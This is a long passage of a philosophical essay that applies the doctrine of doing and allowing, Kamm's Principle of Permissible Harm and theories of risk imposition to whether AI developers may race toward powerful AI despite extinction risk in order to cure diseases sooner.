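In one of Bennett's examples, a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff and John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it. In another, the rock lies beside the vehicle's path and John does not put it in the way. Bennett considers all the ways John could have moved his body at the time. In the first example, only a tiny proportion of them would have dislodged the rock, so the vehicle goes over the cliff because of something John did. In the second, almost all of them would have left the rock beside the path, so the vehicle goes over the cliff because of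 something he did not do.

Put this way, the difference seems trivial. If John could have saved the vehicle and chose not to, it is hard to see why it should count in his favor that many other movements would also have doomed it. Likewise, very few of the things an AI company could do tomorrow would create a superintelligence that kills everyone, while nearly all of them would leave cancer uncured. Bennett would deny that this makes deaths from cancer any easier to excuse.

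Bennett thinks we confuse the distinction between doing and allowing harm with a difference in burden. Requirements tend to be more burdensome than prohibitions, because a prohibition rules out a small part of what we might do, whereas a requirement rules out nearly everything else. He compares a prohibition to banishment *from* Liechtenstein and a requirement to banishment *to* Liechtenstein. A heavy burden can be a good excuse, but then it must excuse doing harm as readily as allowing it. Thoreau once wrote that he would probably not give up his calling to save the universe from annihilation. Bennett remarks that, to be consistent, Thoreau should also refuse to give it up if his calling were destroying the universe.

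An AI company would hardly welcome that comparison, but it shows why premise 3 matters. Suppose a company is permitted not to look for cures because the search would cost too much. If Bennett is right, it is also permitted to race when stopping would cost as much and the expected deaths are equal. Bennett lets people give extra weight to themselves and those close to them, but that favours neither negative duties nor positive ones.

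Quinn replies that Bennett has misdrawn the distinction between action and inaction. Suppose that if Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent it, so by Bennett's test Henry's stillness is positive, like kicking away the rock. Now suppose that a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. Almost everything he could do would kill Bill, so by the same test moving is negative. Quinn thinks that Henry may stay still in the first case if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not move in the second, even to save five. If so, people's moral judgements depend on something other than the proportion of movements that lead to a death, and Bennett's proof that this proportion is unimportant does not show that the original distinction is unimportant.

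*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* suggests that even Bennett's distinction may matter morally. A requirement to move in one specific way puts my body at someone else's service, whereas a requirement to avoid one specific movement leaves me free to do almost anything else.

### Woollard's repair

Frances Howard-Snyder found a different gap in Quinn's argument. Even if my body is mine only if some of my rights can override the greater good, it doesn't follow that these must be my rights against harm. Giving rights concerning the upper half of the body priority over rights concerning the lower half would be silly, but it would also give me some say over my body. Woollard agrees that Quinn's defence is "importantly incomplete" and tries to finish it.

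Woollard imagines that a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. If a boulder is rolling towards Victor, Bob may drive on rather than stop and block it with his car. But if the boulder is blocking the road, he may not clear the way by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Woollard calls pushing it a *causal imposition*, because Bob's behaviour would intrude on Victor's body, which belongs to Victor. Requiring Bob to block the boulder would be a *normative imposition*, because what Bob may do with his own body and car would depend on Victor's needs.

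Woollard argues that for something to belong to me, others must not damage it without my permission, and I must be free to use it for my own purposes. I do not need a guarantee that others will look after it. If rain soaks me while you stand by with a spare umbrella, you may be unkind, but you have not infringed my authority over my body. Rules against doing harm, together with permissions to allow it, provide the protection that ownership requires, whereas a rule about the upper half of the body would not.

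Woollard argues against a weaker kind of belonging, which would protect a person's body equally against harm that others do and harm that others allow. She argues that everyone would then have to use their body to protect everyone else's, and nobody would be free to use their own.

On this account, racing risks a causal imposition on everyone the AI might kill. A duty to race would be a normative imposition on the developer, because its staff and computers would have to serve the sick. The developer imposes on nobody by delaying, because the disease, not the developer, damages the patient's body.

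For Woollard, removing a barrier that belongs to you normally counts as allowing harm. But a gunman does harm rather than merely allowing it, even though pulling the trigger works by removing a part that holds back a spring. She therefore makes an exception for cases where your own property is part of what causes the harm. A developer that strips the safeguards from its own model would seem to fall under this exception if the model then kills someone.

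Woollard's defence shows that the doctrine holds if our bodies belong to us, which a determined consequentialist can deny. She thinks this denial is very implausible, though she admits that a full theory would have to explain why our bodies are ours. She also accepts that strong enough considerations can override ownership, so long as the exceptions do not reduce it to "mere tokenism". She holds that Bob may not kill Victor even to save his own life, but she does not say how many lives would justify the killing.

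Ownership gives the company weaker protection than it gives the people the company endangers. Woollard gives our bodies much stronger protection than our other belongings, and thinks a driver may have to take a heart attack victim to hospital even if doing so seriously damages their car. Owning the computers would therefore be a weak reason for a company to refuse to produce cures if it could do so safely, for instance with narrow medical AI.

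## Kamm: why killing differs from letting die, and when it is permitted

The bathtub case that Foot answered comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) by James Rachels. Smith and Jones each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels argues that if killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have a partial defence in saying that he only let the child die, but that nobody would accept this defence.

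Rachels suspects that killing seems worse than letting die because most killers we hear about have terrible motives, whereas most people we hear of letting someone die are doctors acting humanely. An opponent of delaying AI could argue that, if Rachels is right, we shouldn't mind deaths from racing more than deaths from delay just because developers who race may look greedy and regulators who delay may look prudent.

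Quinn, like Foot, can accept that Smith and Jones are equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Quinn thinks the doctrine of doing and allowing concerns how much it takes to justify a harm, not how much blame people deserve when they have no justification. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out other citizens, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else. Smith and Jones both acted for money, which justifies neither of them. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Woollard suggests asking instead whether, when avoiding a loss justifies letting someone die, it would also justify killing.

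Kamm is less sure that they are. She thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, we could kill Smith but not Jones. She also argues that a property can matter morally in one context and not in another, so the difference between killing and letting die could matter elsewhere even if it does not in the bathroom case. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, replies that one could say this about any pair of examples. Someone who thinks the distinction matters only in some contexts has to explain why.

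Quinn's point offers an explanation. A difference in how much justification a harm requires will not show up when we compare two people who have none. It could show up between developers and regulators, who often have serious reasons for what they do.

### What the victim loses

Kamm also tries to identify what makes killing harder to justify than letting die. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) asks what would have happened to each victim without the agent or any life support the agent provides. The victim of a typical killing would have gone on living, but someone the agent lets die would have died anyway, and so loses only the life the agent's help would have given him.

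Killing occasionally shares this feature of letting die. Suppose a woman is keeping a stranger alive with her own blood and can free herself only by killing him. If she does, he loses only life that she was giving him. Killing him seems easier to justify than killing a stranger who needs nothing from her.

Kamm uses such comparisons as a test. In a passage that Norcross quotes from her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she proposes adding a property essential to letting die to a case of killing. If this makes the killing less bad, and no property of killing makes a case of letting die less bad in the same way, that is evidence of a moral difference between the two. The woman's case suggests that the killing does become less bad. To test the reverse, we can add to a case of letting die the fact that the agent created the threat. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a doctor whose five patients are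 dying of organ failure that he caused. If he does nothing, he lets them die, but having caused their illness makes this worse.

Norcross doubts that the test tells us anything about killing as such. Even if a pint of Guinness is better for you than half a pint, it doesn't follow that a pint is better than a glass, because some glasses hold a pint. If what matters is whether victims lose life they would have had without us, we should compare acts that take such life with acts that don't, whether or not they are killings. An opponent of racing can agree, because the case against racing depends only on whether it takes such life, not on whether that counts as killing.

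A person whom AI killed would lose years that she would have had if the developer had never existed, about 40 of them on Bostrom's average. A patient who dies for lack of a cure loses only years that somebody's help would have given her. The same is true of the centuries that people might live if AI ended ageing. A catastrophe would cost them those centuries too, but they would not have had them without a developer's help. The loss that counts most heavily against racing is therefore the ordinary remainder of people's lives, and for someone with a month to live that is one month. (A ban is harder to place, because patients might have had other people's cures without any help from the government.)

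Norcross also objects that a murder victim loses only what he would have had through the murderer's "help" in not murdering him. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, answers that a killer can give this help only by first presenting a threat, and that the threat is to something the victim had independently of the killer. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that holds back is not giving anyone the next 40 years of their life.

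Kamm thinks it also matters who imposes on whom first, an idea that inspired Woollard's account of imposition. A driver who swerves to miss a pedestrian makes an effort to avoid imposing on him. If she drives into a falling tree to save him, his need imposes on her. A developer that stops racing may lose a fortune, but like the driver who swerves, it does so to avoid imposing on others.

### The Principle of Permissible Harm

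None of this explains why, as most people think, a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Turning the trolley kills someone who would otherwise have lived, whereas doing nothing would only let the five die. Thomson used this case against Foot, but in 2008 she changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the trolley. She also thinks that even Foot's driver, who will kill five people if he does nothing, may not topple a fat man off a bridge so that the man's body stops the trolley. Nor may he stop it with a bomb if a piece of the bomb would kill someone nearby. Since the driver and the bystander may both turn the trolley, and neither may use the bomb, Kamm concludes that how someone kills usually matters more than who does it.

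In Kamm's explanation, if nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away from them is their becoming safe, rather than a cause of their becoming safe later. She calls their safety the *noncausal flip side* of the trolley's turning. The same movement kills the one person, so his death comes from something that already includes the good of saving the five.

By contrast, an explosion that moves the trolley away and kills the bystander is a *mere means* to saving the five, because it causes their safety rather than constituting it. The gas in Foot's hospital case is also a mere means.

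Kamm thinks we may sometimes save the five even if doing so creates a new threat, rather than redirecting an existing one as turning the trolley does. The bomb's creating a new threat is therefore not the essential difference between the two cases. In her example, the five are sitting on a large swivel table. We can turn the table to carry them out of the trolley's path, but once they are safe, their weight dislodges rocks that kill someone. The rocks never threatened the five, yet Kamm thinks we may turn the table, because the five's being safe causes the death.

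She calls the resulting rule the Principle of Permissible Harm. It concerns acts that seriously harm innocent people who threaten nobody, in order to do a greater good for others:

- Such an act is permissible if the greater good, or part of it, causes the lesser harm. It is also permissible if the harm comes from a means that has the good as its noncausal flip side.
- It is impermissible if a mere means to the good directly causes the harm, or if the harm is itself a mere means to the good, as when someone topples the fat man.

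The word "directly" allows an exception. Suppose a gas is harmless in itself but shifts the air, so that germs already in the area reach a bystander. Kamm thinks we may use it to save the five, even if we know the bystander will die.

The principle preserves the difference between harming and failing to aid. In a reply to Derek Parfit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm imagines a trolley case with five people on each track. If harming and not aiding were morally equivalent, it would not matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but clearly he must leave it alone.

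However, it creates a problem for premise 3, that a duty not to harm outweighs a duty to aid when the two conflict. If a bystander may turn the trolley, the duty not to kill does not always take precedence over saving more people. Kamm thinks it is still the stronger duty in another sense, because we must sacrifice more to fulfil it. Similarly, a business contract may require you to give up more than you would have to give up to save a drowning stranger, but you may break the contract to save the stranger. An opponent of racing who accepts her view cannot rely on a general priority of negative duties, and has to show that racing would harm people in a way that her principle forbids.

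### Why the causal route might matter

In an interview published as *Frances Kamm* (Voorhoeve, 2009), Kamm explains why it might matter whether a bomb or a trolley kills a person, even though he is no worse off either way. She distinguishes weighing a person's fate directly against the good of other people, who matter in themselves, from weighing it against a chain of events that matters only for what it leads to. In her lectures, she suggests that turning the trolley *substitutes* one person for the five, whereas the bomb *subordinates* him to something useful to them. On this view, racing would rank people's safety below a technology that is useful to the sick.

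Norcross finds the contrast unconvincing, because the death of the one person on the side track is also acceptable only if it comes with a benefit to the five. Kamm has doubts too. She tells Voorhoeve that when she looks back on her original explanation, she asks herself, "What does this amount to?"

Kamm is more confident about a related idea, which she calls inviolability. If we were permitted to kill one person to stop five others from being killed, then others may use any of us, including the five, in that way. A prohibition may leave more people dead, but it gives everyone a higher status. Shelly Kagan objects that the prohibition also makes everyone less "saveable", and that how much others may do to save us also reflects our status. Kamm answers that a person's worth shows in what we should do to save that person alone, not in how many people we would kill to save a thousand.

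Patients waiting for AI to produce cures have reason to side with Kagan. Their best argument for racing is that there are so many of them, and Kamm's answer implies that their number does not make any one of them more worth saving.

### Kamm's revisions

Kamm has revised the principle several times, partly because of another of Thomson's cases, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would hit them from the other side if one person's body did not stop it. Kamm thinks we may still turn the trolley, although hitting the one person now helps to save the five. *Intricate Ethics* therefore adds a Doctrine of Triple Effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring something about from acting *because* it will come about. We turn the trolley in order to get it away from the five, and because it will hit the one person, but not in order to hit him.

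Jeffrey Brand-Ballard explains in a review of *Intricate Ethics* that Kamm then replaces both this doctrine and the original principle with the Doctrine of Productive Purity. Roughly, a greater good may cause a harm that helps sustain it, but we may not justify a harm by a good that the harm must first produce. The new doctrine still restricts harmful side effects of mere means, except possibly indirect side effects.

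In her 2013 lectures, Kamm gave a counterexample to her earlier Principle of Permissible Harm. A trolley and a tractor are both heading for five people. If we turn the trolley, it will kill one person, but it will also press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley does not by itself make the five safe, so their safety is not the flip side of turning it, yet Kamm thinks we may turn it. She still distinguishes deaths that result from removing a threat from deaths that result from a mere means of removing it. Her revision does not help an AI developer's case, because an AI system would be a means of removing disease.

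### The AI system as a means to cures

Like the gas in Foot's example, a general AI system is a means. Its existence alone would not cure anyone; the cures would come later, from what it discovers. A catastrophe would be a side effect of the system, not of patients getting well. If the system would directly kill people, Kamm's principle prohibits building it, even if it would save more people than it killed.

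AI could also lead to deaths in other ways, which the principle treats differently. The verdicts below assume that fewer people die than are saved.

| How people die | Closest case | Permissible on Kamm's principle? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system kills them | A piece of the bomb hits a bystander | No |
| The system is harmless, but its release alarms two hostile states, which go to war | A harmless gas moves germs towards a bystander | Possibly |
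| Cured people live much longer, and food runs short | The rescued five dislodge rocks | Probably |

The war is a doubtful case because, unlike the germs, it depends on people's decisions. An AI that seized existing missiles would also be hard to classify. The missiles, like the germs, were already there, but the AI would hardly be harmless in itself.

Sick people have no more right than a company to race to build general AI. Kamm says that the five patients may not cure themselves by releasing a gas that kills someone else, but they may cure themselves by harmless means, even if their breathing, once they recover, moves germs that kill another person. On this view, a patients' group could use safe narrow medical AI even if its members' recovery later led to some harm, but it could not build a general AI that endangered everyone.

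Kamm has also applied trolley cases to self-driving cars. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* adapts one of her examples, in which a car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. A human trolley driver in a similar position would clearly have to stop, even if the passenger died as a result. But Woollard warns in *The New Trolley Problem* that designing a machine to do harm may not be morally like doing harm oneself, because the machine is the immediate agent.

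Her warning matters little to the comparison with the gas if AI is only a tool. It matters more if AI is an agent, because Kamm's bombs and gases do not choose whom to kill.

### Whether a catastrophe could be the lesser harm

The principle covers lesser harms that accompany a greater good, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would not be a lesser harm. It would kill the patients too, and if it happened before the AI found any cures, there would be no good to weigh against it. When the bystander turns the trolley, by contrast, one person dies but the five survive.

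A developer might reply that we should compare expected outcomes. Kamm leaves some room for this, since she says we may turn the trolley only if we have good reason to believe that the five will live long enough afterward. At Bostrom's rate, getting cures for everything ten years earlier would save 620 million people. With eight billion people at risk, racing would kill fewer people than that on average only if it added less than about eight percentage points to the chance of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is above this limit, though the full estimate counts only if delay could remove the whole risk. The calculation also ignores everyone who would never be born.

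Even a risk below the limit would not satisfy the principle. Kamm forbids the bomb even though it kills fewer people than it saves.

That prohibition need not be absolute. Voorhoeve suggests that people are more inviolable if killing one of them is permissible only when it saves more than twenty others, rather than just two. In Barnett's ten-year case, racing saves about eight lives for each life lost, so it would be wrong with a threshold of twenty but not with a threshold of two. Kamm's idea of inviolability does not determine which threshold is right.

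### Principles fitted to intuitions

Kamm considers her own judgements about many cases, looks for a principle that fits them all, and then asks whether the principle expresses anything important. She thinks one person's careful analysis achieves more than a survey. Norcross calls the result "Ptolemaic", after the astronomers who kept adding circles to their model of the heavens to make it match what they saw.

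For some of Kamm's judgements, Norcross has also found nobody who agrees, even among people who reject consequentialism. Suppose we have turned a trolley away from five people and towards three, and can now turn it again, towards one. Kamm says we may not, because we could not have turned the trolley directly from the five towards the one at the start. Everyone Norcross asked said that of course we may.

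More widely shared judgements can be unstable too. When Norcross asked his students first about the trolley and then about a surgeon who cuts up one healthy man to save five patients, more than 95% would turn the trolley and about 85% rejected the surgery. When he reversed the order, a much smaller majority would turn the trolley. Howard Nye, in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, argues that eleven morally irrelevant changes can turn a case of harm as a side effect that seems permissible into a case of harm as a means that seems impermissible.

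The exception for indirect harm is especially hard to defend. According to Brand-Ballard, Kamm thinks a bomber in a just war may hit a munitions factory if the vibrations will collapse a school's roof and kill the children inside, but not if pieces of the bomb will kill them. I doubt many people would find the children's deaths easier to justify in the first case. If the exception fails, so does the special treatment of the harmless AI that provokes a war.

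Kamm agrees that intuitions are not enough. She tells Voorhoeve that everyone could share a moral judgement and still be wrong, just as everyone makes certain mistakes about probability. Her principle's implication for racing at least matches her simpler judgement about the gas. Foot shares that judgement, though not everyone does.

Brand-Ballard raises a doubt that applies even to simple cases. He thinks we would not find killing harder to justify than letting die if chances to rescue people had always been more common, and more profitable to ignore, than chances to kill. As things are, most of us have many chances to gain by killing someone and almost none to gain by leaving a stranger to die, so a society that treated killing lightly would lose far more lives than one that treated failures to rescue lightly. A company whose AI could cure diseases would have unusually many chances to save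 strangers, so ordinary intuitions may understate its duty to help. But this is no reason to relax its duty not to kill if its AI could also kill everyone.

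## Whether imposing a risk counts as doing harm

Foot's hospital is certain to kill its sixth patient, but a developer who races may be reckless and still harm no one. The argument against racing works only if the duty not to harm people applies even when the risk doesn't lead to harm, because developers have to decide whether to race before anyone knows the outcome.

If a catastrophe happens, the developer can't defend itself by saying the chance was only 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poisoner who slips small doses into a victim's meals, with a 20% chance that the poison won't work. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed him. Someone who fails to water a plant that nobody else can water makes its death certain, but only lets it die. Whether someone did a harm or allowed it is therefore a separate question from how likely the harm was. It is harder to decide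 how to judge risks that never lead to harm.

### Risks without victims

Suppose a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. Almost everybody thinks the friend has wronged you, even though your life goes on exactly as it would have otherwise. Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a danger that never turns into harm a *pure risk*.

Someone who thinks only outcomes matter could say that the friend has a vicious character but did nothing to you. This view can't guide a decision made before the outcome is known, as an episode recalled by Häggström (2025) in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* shows. Physicists on the Manhattan Project were not sure whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought it very unlikely. The test went ahead in July 1945,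 though their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so judged by the outcome, the physicists endangered nobody in this way. But whether they should have gone ahead depended on the evidence they had at the time. Most consequentialists would agree, since they compare expected outcomes, but they think the risk was bad only because of the deaths it might have caused.

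Other philosophers think that danger is bad for people even if nothing comes of it. Claire Finkelstein argues that it is bad because it frustrates their preference not to be in danger. But a newborn baby has no preferences about its chances of dying, and playing Russian roulette on a baby seems at least as bad as playing it on an adult.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk can do people a nonmaterial harm by taking away safe options, because autonomy requires a good range of options. On his view, putting people at risk is like laying traps on paths they might take, which leaves them fewer safe paths even if they never step in a trap. He admits that not every risk does this harm, since a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from somebody who lives and works in a city.

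A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, doubts that a risk the victim never notices reduces autonomy. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* also rejects Oberdiek's claim, arguing that a risk relative to somebody's evidence does not itself harm anyone. The roulette case supports these doubts, because the sleeper wakes up with every option he had the night before. The forest metaphor fails in another way when applied to AI. Nobody can stay out of the forest, but if every path is equally dangerous, it is unclear whether the danger narrows the choice between them.

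Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, look instead at the relationship between the person who imposes a risk and the people who bear it. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of them, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, told a reporter, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." Maheshwari and Nyholm think such people suffer *domination*, meaning that someone else has unchecked power over them. The standard illustration is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time, even if he never does.

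That fairly describes a few companies deciding how much danger everybody else will live with, but the complaint is about who holds power and has little to do with how dangerous the AI is. A developer under strict democratic control might impose a 10% risk of extinction without dominating anyone. An unaccountable developer could dominate people with a fairly safe product, and a regulator could dominate them through unchecked power over which cures patients may have.

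These accounts may explain why the sleeper has a complaint, but not why it is so serious. If racing were wrong only because it narrowed people's options or left them at a company's mercy, it would be hard to see how that could outweigh millions of deaths from disease. The seriousness has to come from the killing that might follow. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, holds that the wrongness of imposing a risk must ultimately be explained by what would be wrong or bad if the harm occurred. On this view, the argument against racing doesn't need the claim that a pure risk is a harm. The developer has a duty not to kill, and that duty would be worthless if it allowed people to ignore the chance that their actions will kill someone.

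### Why some risks must be allowed

A duty not to harm can't require people to avoid every chance of harming someone, since anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and Tenenbaum states it as a dilemma. If any risk of breaking a prohibition makes an act wrong, nothing is permissible, but if only certainty makes it wrong, everything is permissible, including Russian roulette.

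Requiring the agreement of everyone at risk would not help. In an article that Häggström cites, Sven Ove Hansson points out that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people, such as building a road.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two other possible solutions. The first is that a risk violates someone's rights only above a certain threshold, and the second is that people may impose risks so long as they owe compensation. Both run into practical problems. Compensation would in any case be impossible after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

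A threshold seems more promising, but it has to vary with the harm. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. You then learn that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability. Clearly, you should reconsider pressing it. A risk that a driver may impose on one pedestrian might therefore be far too high for a developer to impose on eight billion people.

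Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the difficulty comes from our idea of risk rather than our idea of rights. Besides asking how probable a harm is, we can ask whether it would happen if things went normally. A careful driver's journey normally hurts nobody, so if it does, we look for something that went wrong, like a burst tyre. A death in a game of Russian roulette needs no such explanation. On this view, it matters a lot whether an AI catastrophe would be a freak accident. Häggström thinks an AI may well end up with goals that conflict with ours unless its makers take care to prevent it. If he is right, a catastrophe would be more like the roulette death than a crash caused by a burst tyre.

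### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström begins by imagining you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you of course say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He lists three differences. The chance of a crash is known, whereas nobody has reliable probabilities for a new AI model. The stakes are far greater with AI. And the driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks all three strengthen the case for restraint.

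The difference in stakes is less one-sided than that. Saving five minutes is a trivial benefit, but if one passenger were bleeding to death and the bridge were the only way to the hospital, the other two might well tell the driver to jump. Häggström describes GPT-5 as a highly useful product. That is fair for one release, but people who favour racing have cures in mind. The taxi case shows that convenience can't justify a 1% risk of death, but it doesn't show what benefit could.

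The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us should name the highest probability of human extinction we would accept from continued AI development. He calls this number a person's *Faust parameter* and puts his own at 2%. He does not consider 2% small, but he thinks other dangers might wipe us out if we don't build advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them justifies the risk. So his figure is not the risk he would accept just to cure cancer, and someone who cared only about cures might choose a different one.

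Häggström won't give his own Faust parameter, except to say that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk. He is unsure even about one in a million, which with eight billion people alive means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, as he puts it. But multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious puzzles in decision theory, so he is unwilling to condemn such a risk based on that calculation alone.

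He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new model from every other company. Assuming that the risks are independent, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. To keep the total to 2% over those 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. (Independence is a simplification. A string of safe releases might be a reason to expect another, or it might only mean that no model had yet been capable enough to be dangerous.)

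Recent estimates are well above 2%. Häggström, writing in August 2025, puts the risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said 10 to 25% in 2023, and his colleague Hubinger has since put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they do not all concern the same event. Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten, for example, covers any existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. Given the uncertainty, Häggström argues that companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

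### How much added risk would be too much

Suppose that racing adds *p* to the probability of a catastrophe that kills *N* people, and that a delay would fail to avert *D* deaths that faster AI development would have prevented. Racing then costs *pN* expected deaths. Someone who gives a harm that one does *w* times the weight of a harm that one allows will compare *wpN* with *D*. (Here *w* does the job that *k* did earlier.) The two sides balance when the added risk is

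*p\** = *D* / (*wN*)

For a one-year delay, we can set *D* at 62 million and *N* at 8.2 billion. A ten-year delay makes *D* ten times as large.

| Weight on harm done (*w*) | *p\** for a one-year delay | *p\** for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.076% | 0.76% |
| 100 | 0.0076% | 0.076% |

When *w* is 1, the one-year figure is the share of humanity that dies in a year. So a consequentialist who counts only lives should refuse to race if racing exposes the average person to a greater risk of death than the ordinary mortality it would spare them. The taxi driver's 1% risk equals about sixteen months of ordinary mortality.

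The estimates by Amodei and Hubinger are not values of *p*, since some danger would remain after any delay. If the total risk is 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile at *w* = 1 if it removes more than about 1/13 of that risk, and at *w* = 10 if it removes more than about 1/130. Barnett's example of a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point falls between two rows of the table. At *w* = 1 he should race, because up to 7.6 points of added risk would be acceptable. At *w* = 10 the limit is 0.76 points, so the delay is narrowly better.

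All these inputs are illustrative. If AI prevented only a tenth of the 62 million deaths, every figure in the table would be ten times smaller. The 8.2 billion leaves out people not yet born. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on this planet. With that number for *N*, the limit at *w* = 1 drops to about six in a billion. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people, but has come to think it an impractical detour when the danger is to people alive now.

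Nobody has measured *w*. Two people who agree that *w* is 10 could still disagree by a factor of ten about *D* or *p*, and then they would be as far apart as a consequentialist and a moderate deontologist who agree about the facts.

### Tenenbaum's objection to multiplying

Tenenbaum would object to *wpN* whatever numbers were put into it. He calls the idea behind it the *multiplicative model*, on which the rightness of an act depends on the value of each possibility multiplied by its probability. Multiplying makes sense for people who want as much of something as they can get, such as investors, but many deontologists don't think of wrongdoing as a quantity to minimise. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, nothing in the theory implies that a 10% chance of lying expresses a tenth of the disrespect.

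In his alternative, risk changes what kind of act someone performs. Killing someone, endangering someone, and being unable to guarantee someone's safety are different acts, and different rules can apply to them. He imagines, for example, a theory that prohibits killing, allows people to endanger someone's life only for a very significant good, and allows trivial risks for the sake of small goods. A high-speed chase might be permissible to catch a murderer, but not to make another driver apologise for cutting you off.

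The probability that an act will kill someone doesn't by itself determine whether the act counts as endangering them. Tenenbaum describes himself as a below-average driver and a very bad shot, so giving a man a lift might be more likely to kill him than firing at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him.

Tenenbaum grants that odds matter. In one of his cases, someone wants to take a shortcut by driving a truck across fields where children play and can't be seen from the cab. If this is wrong during term time, it can't become permissible in the holidays, when more children are around. During the harvest, when the children have strict orders to stay away, the driver may be required to take the shortcut if the truck is carrying food to famine victims. But Tenenbaum denies that we need a formula to explain this. The boundaries between kinds of act can be vague,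 so there need be no exact probability at which a permissible risk becomes impermissible.

MacAskill and Mogensen disagree. Following Seth Lazar, they rank possible outcomes by everything that matters morally, including whether the agent would have killed someone, and weight each by its probability. They consider this compatible with deontology. The formula for *p\** is a crude version of their method.

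Giving up the formula wouldn't be enough to show that racing is wrong, because the rule about endangering has an exception for very significant goods, and curing most diseases is surely one. An opponent of racing would also have to claim that endangering everyone alive is a separate kind of act, as different from a car chase as a car chase is from a trivial risk. That is plausible, but Tenenbaum's rules do not include it.

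Tenenbaum's account bears more directly on what developers must find out. If you have a duty not to serve meat to vegetarian guests, you have to ask a guest from Texas whether they eat meat, even if you think they probably do. How much you need to find out may also depend on the stakes. Suppose the owner of a placid llama knows that it doesn't spit, and so may charge children to stroke it. He then learns that one girl is so allergic to llama saliva that being spat on once would leave her in agony for life. Tenenbaum suggests that the owner no longer knows the llama won't spit, although he has learned nothing new about the llama. Similarly, a company might know that its model is safe when the worst it could do is give rude answers, but not know this on the same evidence when the worst it could do is cause extinction.

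Tenenbaum also treats repeated risks more carefully. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no better than firing a single revolver once with four bullets in it, because the total risk is about the same. Yet most of us accept a criminal justice system that will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years. He thinks the difference depends on whether the separate acts together make up a different kind of action. Running a justice system is more than convicting one person after another, whereas firing six guns is equivalent to taking one more dangerous shot.

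A company that releases a series of increasingly capable models on the way to superintelligence is carrying out a single plan, and it seems closer to the man with six guns. It could not defend the plan by showing that each release was nearly safe. The comparison is less clear when rival companies make the releases and each would prefer the others to stop, because no one has chosen the whole series.

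### The paralysis argument

A duty not to harm might forbid far too much if it covers risks. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that ordinary life imposes enormous risks on other people, and that anyone who takes the duty seriously should therefore try to do almost nothing.

Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Each drive therefore carries a significant risk of changing a conception. If it does, the new person will live for decades, hold up other people in turn, and perhaps cause a fatal crash. In time, the drive may be responsible for hundreds or thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and will have prevented about as many.

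To a consequentialist, the unforeseeable deaths and rescues that an everyday act causes cancel out in expectation. Most deontologists can't say this, because they think saving one person does not make up for killing another. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the point with a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them you get a dollar, but a low total saves someone's life and a high one kills someone. MacAskill and Mogensen think standard deontological views forbid you to roll. If so, it is hard to see how those views can permit you to go out for milk, since that could also save one person or kill another.

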